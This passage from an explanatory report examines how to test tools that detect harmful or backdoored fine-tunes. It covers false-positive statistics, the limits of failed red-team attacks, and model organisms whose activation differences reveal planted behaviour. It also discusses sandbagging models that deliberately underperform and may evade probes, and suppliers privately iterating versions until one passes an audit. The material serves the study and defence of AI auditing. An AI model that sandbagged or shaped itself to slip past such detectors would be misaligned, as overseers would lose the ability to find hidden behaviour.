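Testers can avoid this by setting the threshold on one group of harmless fine-tunes and counting false positives on another. If the second group had 1,000 different models and the tool flagged ten, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. The average fine-tune in these experiments cost $120, so training 1,000 would cost $120,000. A provider could save most of that by using its customers' existing models, but it would first have to establish that they were harmless. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.056%,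 the level at which half the flags would be correct, a tester would need to run the tool on about 5,300 harmless models and get no flags.

Small samples also affect tests of detection. One method that Balappanawar and colleagues tried on image classifiers identified the bad model in 11 of 15 pairs (73%), but random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

### When the red team fails

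One successful attack can prove that a tool fails against the stated adversary, as long as the red team kept to the rules and the behaviour survived, but a failed attack proves much less. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but how much that shows depends on their effort and skill. Developers of defences for image classifiers often failed to break their own defences, which outsiders later broke.

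Suppose a red team prepares 20 models for the clinic's tool and the tool flags all of them. The 95% interval for the share of such models that would pass still extends to 17%. If 17% would pass, a supplier who privately tested ten versions would have about an 84% chance of finding one that passed, assuming the attempts were independent. A more skilled supplier might do better, and the interval doesn't account for attacks the red team didn't think of.

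Testers can check the red team's skill by giving it a second target, such as an older tool with a known weakness. If the team can't beat the older tool either, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new one is robust. Testers should also report, in general terms, everything the team tried, so that a later team can try something else.

### From model organisms to real adversaries

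Even a large and fair test uses model organisms, and these may be easier to audit than the models a real adversary would produce. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 of them, all trained on narrow material. For each, Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through the fine-tune and its base model and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions *j*:

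δⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ in the fine-tune − *h*ⱼ in the base model)

Minder and colleagues then added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, and the output often resembled the training data or revealed its purpose. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given this kind of evidence did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

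Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single topic. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well. Red teams that use this method to build more realistic models therefore have to check again that the behaviour is present.

How much this matters depends on the adversary. Egler and colleagues made their eight harmful fine-tunes by using known attacks on OpenAI's service, so these models are close to what a provider would face. The main uncertainty is which attacks real customers would choose. The clinic's supplier would probably train on a wide range of ordinary patient conversations to make a product it could sell, so a tool that reads activations may work better on model organisms trained on narrow data than on the supplier's model.

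For accidental faults, testers can use real fine-tunes, as Yoshida's team did with the 213 models it downloaded, and don't need to imitate anything.

Test results carry over least reliably when the adversary is the model itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out that its models may not have clearly represented themselves as deliberately underperforming, because the red team had trained the behaviour in as something like a reflex. A model that did represent itself this way might give a deception probe more to detect. The trial game weakly supports this, since probes and incriminating questions worked better there on a model trained on examples of deliberate underperformance. But a real sandbagger might not represent itself as underperforming either, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.
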